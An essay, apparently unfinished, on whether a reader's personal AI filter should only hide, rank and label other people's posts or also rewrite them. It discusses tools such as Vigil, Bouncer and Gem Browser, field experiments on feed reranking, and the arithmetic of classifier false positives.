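# Should a personal AI agent remove content or rewrite it?

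## What a reader's own filter can do to a post

A personal AI agent is software that runs on a language model and acts on behalf of one person. Some agents change what that person sees in a social media feed, on a news page or in an inbox. They can leave other people's writing as it is and decide only which pieces appear, in what order and with what notes attached. They can also rewrite it, for example by replacing a post with a calmer version or a headline with a plainer one.

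Editors have always both removed and rewritten content, but they work for the publication and finish before the public sees anything. The agent works afterwards, for a single reader, and the author normally never finds out. Three parties are involved. The *reader* is the person the agent filters for. The *author* is the person or outlet whose post, article or message passes through the filter. The *provider* is the company or developer that makes the agent and gives it its standing instructions. These three can easily disagree about whether the agent should only remove content or may also rewrite it.

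### How a feed gets its order

A feed is a list of items from many authors that software assembles for one reader and extends as the reader scrolls. The simplest feeds run newest first. Large platforms mostly rank instead, and X (formerly Twitter) has published enough of its code to show how. According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation that accompanies the code, the "For You" feed gathers posts from accounts that the reader follows, adds posts from a global pool, and ranks the two sets together. A model predicts how likely the reader is to do various things with each post, and the post's score is a weighted sum of those predictions:

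score(p) = w₁·P₁(p) + w₂·P₂(p) + … + wₖ·Pₖ(p)

Each P is the probability of one action, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the formula Twitter released in 2023, the first that any major platform had made public, used the same arithmetic. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the engineers had removed all the hand-built features from the code that X released in January 2026, and the model instead bases its predictions on the reader's own record of likes, replies and shares.

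An invented post shows what the sum does. A resident of some town writes:

> Council votes Tuesday on closing the Elm Street clinic. Anyone who backs this is a heartless idiot. Come at 6.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, and the model predicts that a certain reader has a 3% chance of liking this post and a 5% chance of replying, probably in anger. The post's score is 0.03 + 0.50 = 0.53. A polite notice of the same meeting, with a 6% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, so it ranks much lower. These numbers are made up and the real sum has more terms, but every term is based on a forecast of what the reader will do on the platform.

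A reader's own filter applies the reader's stated rule, perhaps "no personal insults" or "local news first", to whatever the platform sends. The platform's ranking still affects what the reader sees, because the filter can only work on the posts that arrive unless it has some way of fetching others.

Platforms label and rewrite posts too, so a reader's agent differs from them in whose instructions it carries out. In an experiment with its Discover feed, Google put AI-made headlines on publishers' articles. PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours* gives the example "BG3 players exploit children" (BG3 is the video game *Baldur's Gate 3*). Google did this on its own initiative. A reader's agent might have made the same mistake, but it would have been rewriting headlines at the reader's request.

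### Where the filter sits

Web engineers have long called software in this middle position a *user agent*. *Towards a local-first, trustworthy Web* quotes Mark Nottingham's RFC 8890, which describes a user agent as an intermediary "between a service and the end user". A browser, the most familiar example, lets a site display content and run code, but only inside a sandbox, so that users don't have to trust every site with the whole machine. Readers' filters extend that role from limiting what a site's code may do to changing what its page shows.

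Many of these filters are browser extensions, small programs that can inspect and modify each page after the site has delivered it. *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) describes one that looks for phrases that play on cognitive biases, such as loaded language. One component runs on every page the reader opens, extracts the text (with a special parser for X) and tracks which post is on screen. When the reader clicks "Analyze", the extension sends the text to a detector, which can be a list of word patterns, a small language model inside the browser, a model on the reader's own machine or a commercial model in the cloud. Only the cloud option sends text off the machine. The extension then underlines the phrase it has found. The reader can call up an explanation, hide the post, or press "Rewrite", which replaces the original on the page with a model's version and changes the button to "Restore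 Original".

The analysis took a median of 3.4 seconds with the in-browser model and 3.9 seconds with the cloud model on the laptop that Kang and colleagues used. Vigil also has an automatic mode, which covers each new post until it has been hidden or rewritten, so the reader never sees the original first. Vigil's buttons for hiding and rewriting are next to each other. Once an extension can change the page, no technical obstacle keeps a tool that removes content from rewriting it too.

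Elsewhere the obstacle is real. The social network Bluesky lets outside developers build feeds for its users, one form of what researchers call middleware (third-party software between a platform and its users that selects, orders or labels content by rules the user has chosen). As Bluesky's *Custom Feeds* sets out, the process has these steps:

1. The reader opens a custom feed in the app, and a Bluesky server asks the developer's server for it.
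2. The developer's server returns a "skeleton", which is a list of the addresses of posts with a little optional metadata.
3. The Bluesky server looks up each address, fills in the text, the author and the counts, and sends the completed feed to the reader.

The developer can choose posts by any method, and Bluesky suggests a language model or a keyword matcher for a feed on one topic. But the developer's server sends back the posts' addresses, not their text, so no model behind the feed can change the wording of the clinic post.

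An assistant that fetches pages itself is at the other extreme. *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation* (Wright, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic began to put a browser inside Claude Cowork, part of its Claude desktop app, so that users don't need a separate Chrome extension for many routine tasks. Google has instead put its assistant inside the browser, where it summarizes articles, pages and threads, according to Google's *Meet Gemini in Chrome*. A reader who asks an assistant for the morning's local news may get a paragraph in the assistant's words and never open a page with the resident's own words. Here rewriting is the default, and the reader sees the original text only if the provider deliberately chooses to show it or the reader asks for it.

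### The operations defined

Let F = (p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) be the feed as it arrives. Each p is an *item*, the smallest piece its author published to stand alone, such as a post, an article, or an email. The filter's main operations are as follows.

- *Selection* returns a list whose members all come from F. The list may be shorter than F, in which case the filter has hidden something, or it may be in a different order, in which case the filter has ranked. The text of every item on it stays as it was.
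- *Labeling* returns each p together with a tag t, as the pair (p, t). The tag is a visible note, warning or color, and p itself does not change.
- *Rewriting* shows g(p) in the place of p, where g is some procedure, nowadays usually a language model, that turns the author's words or images into different ones.
- *Substitution* shows q in the place of p, where q is an existing item by a different author, under that other author's name.

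When a filter only selects or labels posts, the resident wrote every word that appears under her name, so a reader who quotes a post back to her or gets angry about it is responding to something she wrote. When the filter shows a rewrite, g(p), the reader can't infer from her name on the post that she wrote what it says, even if the rewrite is excellent and keeps most of her words.

The property concerns only attribution, not whether the filter is fair or wise. A filter that hid every post defending the clinic and showed every post against it would still satisfy the property.

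The table shows the clinic post after each operation and after two variants, a blur and a summary, that the definitions don't yet cover.

| Operation | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Hidden | Nothing |
| Ranked lower | The full post, forty items further down |
| Labeled | The full post, with the note "Contains an insult" above it |
| One phrase blurred | Council votes Tuesday on closing the Elm Street clinic. Anyone who backs this is a ▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒ ▒▒▒▒▒. Come at 6. |
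| Summarized | The author opposes closing the Elm Street clinic and urges people to attend Tuesday's council vote at 6. |
| Rewritten | Council votes Tuesday on closing the Elm Street clinic. I think closing it would be a serious mistake. Come at 6. |
| Substituted | A local newspaper's post, under the newspaper's own name: "Council to vote Tuesday on future of Elm Street clinic" |

Hiding the post removes both the insult and the date. Ranking it lower may do the same, but less predictably, because the result depends on how far the reader scrolls before Tuesday. Labeling it leaves all the text in place, including the insult.

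The summary adds a claim that isn't in the post. Its phrase "Tuesday's council vote at 6" gives 6 as the time of the vote, but the resident wrote only "Come at 6", which may be when the vote starts or when protesters gather outside beforehand. The rewritten version avoids this error but changes the target of the resident's criticism from the people who back the closure to the policy itself. This makes the resident seem like someone who argues about policies in measured terms. A council member who backs the closure and reads the rewrite would get the wrong idea of how a conversation with the resident might go.

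### Borderline cases

Definitions of this kind earn their keep on awkward examples, and tools already on the market (or nearly) supply several.

An explanation that the filter adds is labeling as long as the reader can see where the author's text ends. Vigil, for example, underlines a phrase and shows the name of a bias and a short comment when the pointer passes over it. This is labeling, and would be even with a long comment, because the author's sentence is intact and the comment is visibly someone else's. It would stop being labeling if the comment moved inside the post, as in "Come at 6 (the meeting starts at 7)." The addition might be true and useful, but it would read as the resident's own remark because it appears under the resident's name.

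Labels can also end up hiding posts. In the documentation of the AT Protocol, the open standard on which Bluesky runs, a label is a separate record consisting mainly of a source, a subject (the address of the thing it describes) and a short value such as a tag. Attaching one does not change the post, but it can change what the reader sees. According to Bluesky's account of its moderation system, a label can cover a post's content with a warning. The reader sets each label to "hide", "warn" or "ignore", and "hide" removes the post from feeds altogether. Among the protocol's examples, a spider warning covers only the images, while a misinformation label covers nothing and adds an alert. The same label can therefore add a note, cover content or remove a post from the feed, depending on the reader's settings. The author's words stay unchanged and separate from the label in all three cases, but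 "we only label" does not fully describe a filter that can keep posts out of a feed.

A summary should be judged by whether the original stays on the screen and whose name is on the new text. A summary in a side panel next to the open article works as a long label, but the same summary in the article's place is a rewrite. If it also carries the author's name and picture, as it would in a feed that showed the resident's photograph beside the summary in the table, the reader will take the filter's words for the resident's. An assistant that presents the summary as its own ("a resident is asking people to come at 6") still replaces the post, but it doesn't attribute its wording to the resident. Rewriting can therefore be honest about authorship, though the definition doesn't require it to be, whereas selection always is.

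Translation replaces almost everything the author typed. A French version of the clinic post keeps only the street name and a numeral or so, which makes it a rewrite by the definition. The translator also has to make choices that English let the resident avoid. "Come" becomes *viens* if the post addresses a friend and *venez* if it addresses a crowd, and "6" becomes *18 h* only if the translator concludes that the council meets in the evening. Still, hardly anyone would object to this rewrite, because the reader knows it is a translation and could not have used the original.

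A filter can also change only how a page looks. *How To Redesign Every Web Page You're On* (roy-shell5, March 2026) presents Polish, an open-source extension that uses AI to restyle pages, for example by enlarging the type. The words stay the same, and it would be odd to say that a reader with poor eyesight who enlarges the type is tampering with the author's text. In terms of the separating property, this kind of restyling belongs with selection and labeling.

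Gem Browser is an experimental iPhone browser that Vidy Thatte, an engineer at Google DeepMind, built as a side project. Its update of 27 July 2026 lets readers open any real website and have Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast Google model, lay a new design over it, such as Facebook as a punk zine or Google Search as a comic book. Dellinger (2026), in *This AI Browser Is Building the Front End for the Dead Internet*, objected that a newspaper has usually put some thought into how a story looks, and that a filter undermines it. Vargas (2026), in *Gem Browser imagines an internet where every website is yours to redesign*, raised the same worry. This objection is fair in some cases, since the size and position of a headline show readers how important an editor considers the story. Dellinger also objected that nothing guarantees the model will not invent something and insert it into the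 text.

Gem's early history supports that second objection. When Thatte first showed the program on 22 July, it did not load websites. According to *Every URL becomes a Prompt*, an article on the trade site it-daily, it sent every address to the model, which generated its own version of the page, or made up a site if the address did not exist. A tester from XDA Developers entered a nonexistent address based on their own name and got a convincing portfolio page, with a link to an equally fictitious LinkedIn profile that included a follower count. This early version could also redisplay a page in about two dozen styles, including a plain terminal and Windows 95. In one case in the XDA test, the model kept a news article's headlines but regenerated all of the body text.

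A reader who asked only for a page to look like a terminal would have received an article that no journalist wrote. A tool can restyle a page by sending the browser instructions about fonts and colors, which doesn't change the text. But if it passes the page through a language model and displays the output, the model can change any word. Whether a restyled page is a rewrite depends on which method the tool used. The reader can't tell from the screen, but a program could by comparing the words before and after.

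The Firefox extension *Pas de racolage, merci* (roughly "No clickbait, thanks"), from November 2026, poses the opposite puzzle because it changes almost everything in view but invents nothing. According to its developer, Heremik (2026), it scores each headline in the French edition of Google News by rules for French, which look for questions, teasers such as *voici pourquoi* ("here is why"), concealed subjects ("this new software"), hyperbole and emojis. When a headline scores as clickbait, the extension loads Google's page of other outlets' coverage of the same story, picks the most factual headline there, and swaps in that outlet's headline, link, name, logo and picture. The only other visible change is a small ⇄ icon that marks the swap and shows the original headline when the pointer rests on it.

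The extension doesn't use a language model when it runs, though Heremik used AI to help write it. Its rules are based on more than 1,000 real headlines. On headlines not used for tuning, it catches about two-thirds of the clickbait, with very few false alarms. It cannot replace anything when Google offers no alternative coverage, and its rules cannot detect irony or interpret meaning.

By the definitions this is substitution, and it passes the attribution test because *L'Équipe* wrote the headline that appears under its logo. If F includes all the coverage that Google lists for each story, this can also be described as selection from a larger feed, since the extension hides one member and promotes another. *Clean Google News* (MarquiGael, 2024), an older extension for the same site, hides any article containing an advertising keyword and puts nothing in its place. "Pas de racolage, merci"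 does the same with shopping deals presented as articles.

Substitution can change the subject. In one of Heremik's examples, a clickbait headline promises to reveal what a meal costs at former rugby player Sébastien Chabal's new restaurant. The replacement reports that he has opened a restaurant at the Marché du Lez in Montpellier. It is plainer but leaves out the price, so a reader who wanted to know that is worse off. Another example works much better, replacing a headline about "certain" lozenges that pharmacies no longer sell with one that names the brands. Even when every word is authentic and correctly signed, substitution can change what the reader learns, depending on how closely the second article matches the first.

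Even the smallest edit, deleting one word, can reverse the meaning of a reply. Suppose a neighbor replies to the clinic post, "I am not in favor of closing it", and a filter deletes the word "not". The neighbor wrote all the remaining words, in that order, but the reader now believes the opposite of what the neighbor thinks. This edit satisfies the separating property if the property is applied word by word, which makes that reading of it useless. The property has to apply to the item as a whole, so the text under the author's name must be the complete text that the author published.

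Hiding a post and deleting a word are formally the same operation, since both remove an item from a sequence. But they affect the remaining items differently. A post means roughly the same without the post above it, because its author wrote it to stand alone, whereas deleting a word from a sentence can reverse the meaning of the words next to it.

Some posts depend on others. Suppose a resident posts the date of a council vote and later writes, "Correction: the vote is Wednesday." If the filter hides the correction, the reader sees only the first post and goes to the council on the wrong day. Similarly, the meaning of a reply such as "Yes, absolutely" can change if the filter hides or rewrites the post it answers. A careful filter would have to keep or hide a whole thread, or a post together with its correction.

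Nobody would design a filter to delete "not". A filter that deletes insults, on the other hand, is an obvious thing to build, and it does the same sort of thing to the clinic post:

> Council votes Tuesday on closing the Elm Street clinic. Come at 6.

The post is now a neutral notice that a supporter of the closure could have written to bring out other supporters. Removing the insult also removed the resident's opposition, because the sentence with the insult was the only one that took a side.

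Blurring is safer, since the reader can see that something is missing. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) presents DIY-MOD, an extension for readers with personal sensitivities that offers blurring as one of its treatments for text. With "heartless idiot" blurred, the reader still knows that the resident condemns the people who back the closure. But the reader will guess at the missing words, and may guess something fouler than "heartless idiot". The choice of phrase also matters a good deal. If "closing" were blurred, the reader would know that there was a vote on doing something to the clinic, but not what.

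Removing part of a post can therefore act as rewriting, most easily when the filter closes the gap and leaves no mark. A setting to "just take out the insults" changes what authors appear to have said, even though the software adds no words.

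## Hiding, ranking and labeling: what they achieve and what they miss

Cutting words out of a post is risky, so an obvious rule for a reader's agent is to keep every post whole and decide only whether to show it, where to put it and what label to attach. Most people who have argued for giving readers their own filters meant something like this. They usually call it middleware, and debate about it began before language models made it cheap.

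### The middleware proposal

In January 2020 a Stanford program convened scholars to study the power of Google, Facebook, Twitter, Amazon and Apple. The group published its conclusions that November in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) recount in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* that the group wanted outside software to "add an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". A reader could then stay on Facebook but pick someone else to rank posts, check facts or screen out hate speech.

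The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who led the group, was more worried about the platforms' power than about toxic posts. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) argues that a liberal democracy has no legitimate way to stamp out false or hateful political speech, and that policy should instead target the ability of a few companies to amplify or silence it. A year before Elon Musk bought Twitter, Fukuyama asked readers who trusted platforms with that power to imagine the company under a media tycoon instead of Jack Dorsey, its chief executive at the time.

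Daphne Keller, a Stanford specialist in platform law and a former Google lawyer, liked the idea of middleware but named four problems with it in a companion essay also called *The Future of Platform Power* (Keller, 2021). Newcomers would have to process enormous amounts of platform data, and someone would have to pay them. Judging content is also expensive, since Facebook alone employed tens of thousands of moderators. The fourth problem is that readers can hand over their own data but not other people's, and much of what appears on Facebook is visible only to friends. If middleware could not see those posts, it might miss content from more than 80% of Facebook's users.

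Keller gives an early example of how costly it is to judge content. In the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people subscribe to lists from curators they trusted. A churchgoer might use their church's blocklist, and someone else might block most sexual content but add a list from Planned Parenthood to keep health information. No curators came forward, because the work was hard and thankless and nobody had arranged to pay them.

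Fukuyama largely accepted these points and narrowed the plan. The 2020 report had left open how much middleware would do, from taking over a platform's whole interface to only adding notes, like NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rates the credibility of news sources. By 2021 the group thought only the lighter kind was politically feasible. Fukuyama said the issue of whether middleware should be able to block posts as well as label them "needs much further thought".

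So the argument was about labeling versus blocking, and rewriting hardly came up. Three years later, Hogg and colleagues discussed ranking feeds, labeling posts and hiding them. Researchers had run a few small experiments on changing the text itself, including headlines that readers found misleading, but there was little to debate while no cheap software could rewrite a whole feed.

Bluesky has come closest to building what the Stanford group described. By late 2024 its popular custom feeds included "Art", for artists' posts, and "Blacksky", which gathers posts by users who identify as Black. Readers can also subscribe to labelers, which are independent services that tag posts and accounts, and can report posts to them. Hogg and colleagues call the early results mixed. Volunteer teams struggled with the volume of requests, a form of Keller's cost problem, and some disbanded over disagreements.

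The big platforms have been less welcoming. Twitter once let users export lists of the accounts they had blocked, and a service called Block Together used this feature to let people share their lists, but Twitter later withdrew the feature. In April 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market* described the middleware market as "still-nascent" and noted that attention had moved from compelling large platforms to cooperate toward open networks such as Bluesky.

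Another route in 2026 is to work without the platform's cooperation. Hogg and colleagues estimate that users of X post perhaps 500 million items a day, so replacing the platform's entire ranking system is beyond a small company. A browser extension's task is much easier because it handles only the few dozen posts at a time that the platform has already chosen for one reader.

### A filter in plain language

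Bouncer, which the AI company Imbue released in April 2026, is a current example. In *Bouncer*, Philipose (2026) describes giving up X's "For You" tab because it was upsetting, feeling happier, and then missing the news of local politics and events that the feed had supplied. Bouncer is meant to remove the unwanted posts and keep the useful ones. The reader types a description of what to filter out, which can be a topic or something as vague as "arrogance" or "pessimism". A language model, the openly available Gemma 4 26B-A4B, judges whether each post fits the description, and Bouncer removes the posts that do. By August it was available for Chrome, Firefox and the iPhone, but it worked only on X.

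Two of Keller's problems look much smaller with Bouncer, because the model does the curators' work and can apply a category the reader has just made up. Privacy is still a problem because Imbue runs the model in its own data center, and so receives posts by people who have never heard of Bouncer. That matters less on X, where most posts are public, than it would on Facebook. Imbue is working on a version that runs on the reader's own device.

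Philipose also expects Bouncer to retrain the platform. X's ranking learns from likes and replies, and readers can't like or answer posts they never see, so over a day or two the feed should contain less of what Bouncer removes. This is plausible, but Philipose gives no measurements of it. The same mechanism would also amplify Bouncer's mistakes. If Bouncer wrongly removes posts about the town council, the missing likes and replies will suggest that the reader doesn't care about the council, and X may show fewer of those posts.

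### What reranking has changed

Two field experiments show what happens when software reorders real feeds. Both used browser extensions, and both ran around the US election of 2024.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two parallel experiments with Democrats and Republicans who used X and saw at least some politics there. A language model checked every political post in their feeds for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of what participants saw. After three days with no changes, a browser extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other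 it moved extra hostile posts up. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed, and 1,256 people finished the study.

The demotion cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. Participants then rated their feelings toward the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did on a 0-to-100 thermometer. Those who saw more hostile posts were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the long-term American trend in these feelings, but the 95% interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. Demotion also made participants about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad out of 100 while they scrolled, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in mood. Time on the site, likes and reposts did not change significantly either. The study, *Reranking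 partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025.

About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But people who use such a filter every day may also not notice that it is hiding posts, which is a reason to mark hidden posts.

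In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Over six months, they compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

| Alternative | What it did to the feed | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that a classifier rated high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Ranking |
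| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | Ranking |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Substitution |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Substitution |
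| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources on topics the reader follows | Addition |

Adding a post is neither selection nor substitution, because the new post comes from outside the feed and doesn't replace any post in it. Like the other four, it leaves every author's words unchanged.

Across all five alternatives combined, the researchers' index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, about a seventh of what social scientists conventionally call a small effect. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Two of the alternatives, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and "Add News", produced significant reductions individually. Participants spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, but each change was less than half a minute a day.

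The longer experiment is discouraging for readers who hope a filter will make their time online more pleasant. Participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms than the control group did, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side. These results may not carry over to a reader's own agent. The researchers assigned the algorithms at random, so nobody had chosen their feed, and someone who writes the rule "no personal insults" may like the result better. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feed on their phones.

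### The argument for stopping at whole posts

None of these interventions changed anyone's words. One can argue from four premises that a reader's agent should never go further.

1. When a filter only hides, ranks or labels, every post on the screen is the complete text that its author published.
2. The filter's mistakes with posts are therefore omissions. It can keep a post from the reader, but it can't put words in the author's mouth.
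3. Such a filter is easier to audit than one that rewrites, because a program can compare the posts that arrived with the posts that appeared.
4. An agent should prefer the method whose mistakes do less harm and are easier to find.

It follows that the agent should not rewrite content. Few people would dispute the last premise, so the argument depends on how strong the other three are.

The first claim is true only of individual posts. Suppose the resident who opposes closing the clinic writes ten posts about it, eight with budget figures and two with insults, and a neighbor has told the agent to show "lively arguments". The neighbor sees only the two insulting posts, word for word, and gets a false idea of the resident. A filter set to hide insults would show only the eight posts with budget figures, which is an equally partial picture.

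Labels can mislead without hiding anything. Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, had participants judge whether tweets were accurate while an AI learned from each person's answers and predicted the next ones. When participants could see the predictions, their own judgments moved toward them. This effect grew over time but weakened when participants had to give reasons for their judgments. The AI knew only what that one participant had taught it, so people were deferring to an imperfect prediction of their own judgments. A label such as "probably false" leaves the author's text intact but may still lead readers to a conclusion before they have thought about it.

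Labels have one clear advantage over hiding, which is that people still know the post exists. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that some people want to see false posts because their friends and relatives will see them too and may need correcting. A person whose home address is circulating online also needs to know about it, and Hogg and colleagues note that hiding abuse from its target does little good if everyone else can still read it.

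The second premise, that an omission is a mild mistake, is sometimes true, since nobody is worse off for missing one joke among hundreds. But under the rule "no personal insults", a filter correctly hides the resident's post about Tuesday's vote, because the post contains an insult. The filter does what the reader asked and the reader still misses the vote, so a better classifier would not help.

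### When the classifier is wrong

Classifiers make mistakes, and the number of posts a filter wrongly hides depends heavily on how rare the unwanted ones are. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. By majority, the raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%. Even if the model had caught every toxic comment, it would have wrongly flagged about 14% of all comments. The two totals are consistent with a model that catches 65% of toxic comments and flags 18.8% of the others.

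Take a feed of 1,000 posts, of which 5% are hostile, and apply the same rates:

- hostile posts hidden: 50 × 0.65 = 32.5
- harmless posts hidden: 950 × 0.188 = 178.6
- hostile share of everything hidden: 32.5 / 211.1 ≈ 15%

So the filter hides about 211 posts, only about 33 of them hostile, and misses another 17 or 18 hostile posts. This lowers the hostile share of the feed from 5% to 2.2%, but the reader also loses about 179 posts that weren't hostile.

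In general, if a fraction π of posts is hostile, the filter catches a fraction t of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then

hostile share of hidden posts = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, the share of hidden posts that are hostile depends mostly on f. With the other two numbers unchanged, f would have to drop from 18.8% to about 3.4% for half of the hidden posts to be hostile. Human raters don't reach that rate either. A single rater, judged against the majority of the others, wrongly flagged 6% of harmless comments even among those easiest to judge, the ones that never use the word "you". At that rate, a rater going through the 1,000 posts would flag 57 harmless ones, which is more than the 50 hostile posts in the whole set.

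These figures are for toxicity in general, in news comments that raters read without seeing what each one replied to. Bouncer uses another model and lets readers define their own categories, so its error rates may be quite different. A reader with a low tolerance for rudeness might also be glad to lose some comments that most raters let pass. Still, when a filter looks for something uncommon, even a low error rate can mean that many of the comments it flags are false positives.

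False alarms are also more common in comments that address someone. Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those that contained four or more. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among harmless comments, 61% of those six or more replies deep in a thread address someone, compared with 23% of those that start a thread. A filter with this bias would therefore tend to remove conversations, including polite replies to the reader. All seven models that Yue tested had the bias, so switching to another model may not help. A stricter threshold doesn't remove it either. When the models flagged only as many comments as the raters had, they still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

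Ranking softens the consequences of a mistake, because a wrongly flagged post moves down the feed but stays in it. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) prefer ranking to deletion for roughly this reason. In their method, a language model compares posts two at a time and picks the more harmful one, or neither. The posts it picks most often go to the bottom of the feed. They tested this on simulated feeds of 20 items with GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models that are now old. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since even 20 items make 190 pairs.

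Classifier errors also matter for the third premise, about auditing. An auditor can easily check that a filter has left the words alone and count the posts it has moved. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, reported that their extension demoted an average of 85.4 posts per person per day. Checking a rewrite is much harder, because the auditor must judge whether two texts have the same meaning. But deciding whether a filter hides the *right* posts also takes judgment, and a high accuracy score doesn't settle it. Yue uses a standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With a model that scores 0.9, which is very high, toxicity could still appear to rise by 1.65 percentage points with each level of replies, when according to human raters it falls slightly. A provider could truthfully advertise that score for a filter that hides far too many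 replies.

An auditor can find such a bias by having people label a well-chosen sample. In Yue's simulations, about a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false trend in Haiku's output. So selection is easier to audit than rewriting, but only if the auditor can see what the filter hid and can pay people to read some of it.

### Filter bubbles

Hogg and colleagues say the most common criticism of middleware is that people will use it to shut out everyone who disagrees with them. Readers could choose feeds that confirm what they already believe or, at the extreme, something like a "QAnon feed". Fact-checking labels would reach only people who asked for them, and Americans' trust in fact-checkers divides along party lines. In Tech Policy Press' *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*, Nathalie Maréchal raised a similar concern. She thought self-selected bubbles would be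 just as bad and wanted to reform the platforms' advertising business instead. In Columbia News' *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*, the legal scholar Olivier Sylvain said that treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now", which is that platforms know much more than their users.

Fukuyama concedes that middleware might deepen polarization for some people, but argues that concentrated control of political speech is the greater danger and that suppressing toxic speech is not a legitimate alternative. Middleware would also replace a selection that large platforms already personalize for each reader, and those companies profit from readers' attention.

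Stray and colleagues describe earlier research with Meta in which people's attitudes toward the other party did not change when Facebook showed them less from sources that shared their politics. In the experiment on X, moving hostile posts down made those attitudes slightly warmer, and moving them up made them colder by about as much. If the Facebook and X results hold up, exposure to hostility affects these attitudes more than a shortage of opposing views does, and a filter for tone need not polarize anyone. But a reader who asks for more partisan outrage will probably feel colder toward the other side. None of these experiments shows what years inside a self-chosen feed would do.

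Filtering posts by tone can also favor one side of a dispute. In the dispute over the clinic, the people who stand to lose their doctor may well be angrier than the people who want to save money. If so, a filter that hides insults will remove more of the first group's posts, even if it makes no errors, and the reader will underestimate opposition to the closure.

Hogg and colleagues suggest measuring whether a service connects people across political divides or drives them apart. Services with poor scores might carry a warning, lose certification or have to meet a minimum standard. They admit it is unclear who should set the standard, and any minimum takes back some of the control middleware was supposed to give readers. The "Add News" result suggests a gentler option, in which the agent adds a few posts from outside the reader's usual sources without hiding any others.

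The filter-bubble objection applies to rewriting as well as selection, since an agent that rewrites posts could reinforce a reader's opinions just as thoroughly. The effect of millions of people using such agents is a larger question. But hiding also has its own drawback. An angry post from the other side may be the only place where the reader would have seen that side's reasons, and a filter that works on whole posts can't remove the anger and keep the reasons.

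## The argument for rewriting: keeping what removal throws away

An agent that is to keep the reasons in an angry post and drop the anger has to change the post itself. The same is true of a photograph in which one object upsets a reader who would like to see the rest. The case for letting the agent make such changes goes like this:

1. One post often contains something that hurts a particular reader and something that the same reader values.
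2. Hiding the post takes away both.
3. A model can change the harmful part and leave the valuable part.
4. The reader is better off with the changed post than with no post.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the last two steps. Suppose a post has value v for a reader and does that reader harm h. Showing it is worth v − h, and hiding it is worth 0. A rewrite keeps a fraction a of the value and a fraction b of the harm. It also has a cost c, which includes waiting for the model and wondering what the original said. So

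value of the rewrite = av − bh − c

If v is 5 and h is 8, showing the post leaves the reader worse off by 3. A rewrite that keeps 80% of the value (a = 0.8) and 10% of the harm (b = 0.1), with c at 1, is worth 4 − 0.8 − 1 = 2.2, which is better than showing or hiding the post. If c is 4, the rewrite is worth −0.8, so hiding is better. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure v or h this precisely, but the formula shows that the choice depends on whether a model can lower b without also lowering a, and on how large c is.

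### Readers whom ordinary posts hurt

The fullest evidence comes from DIY-MOD, the extension for personal sensitivities. Before building it, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed 12 people recruited through university mailing lists, mental health forums and Reddit communities about phobias and post-traumatic stress. All 12 recalled recent distress over content that most people would scroll past.

One man, whom the researchers call Rex, was recovering from binge-eating disorder. Pictures of food gave him cravings and obsessive thoughts, and his friends photographed nearly every meal. He wanted to see his friends in the photos and know who had been at which gathering. He had already blocked several accounts, but that removed his friends along with the food.

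Similarly, for a person with a phobia of jewelry, blocking the phobia's tag would hide the upsetting pictures but also the conversations among people who shared the phobia. Political posts reminded a veteran with post-traumatic stress of his service. He said that when someone he valued posted about politics, he would just "miss out on everything else they have to say."

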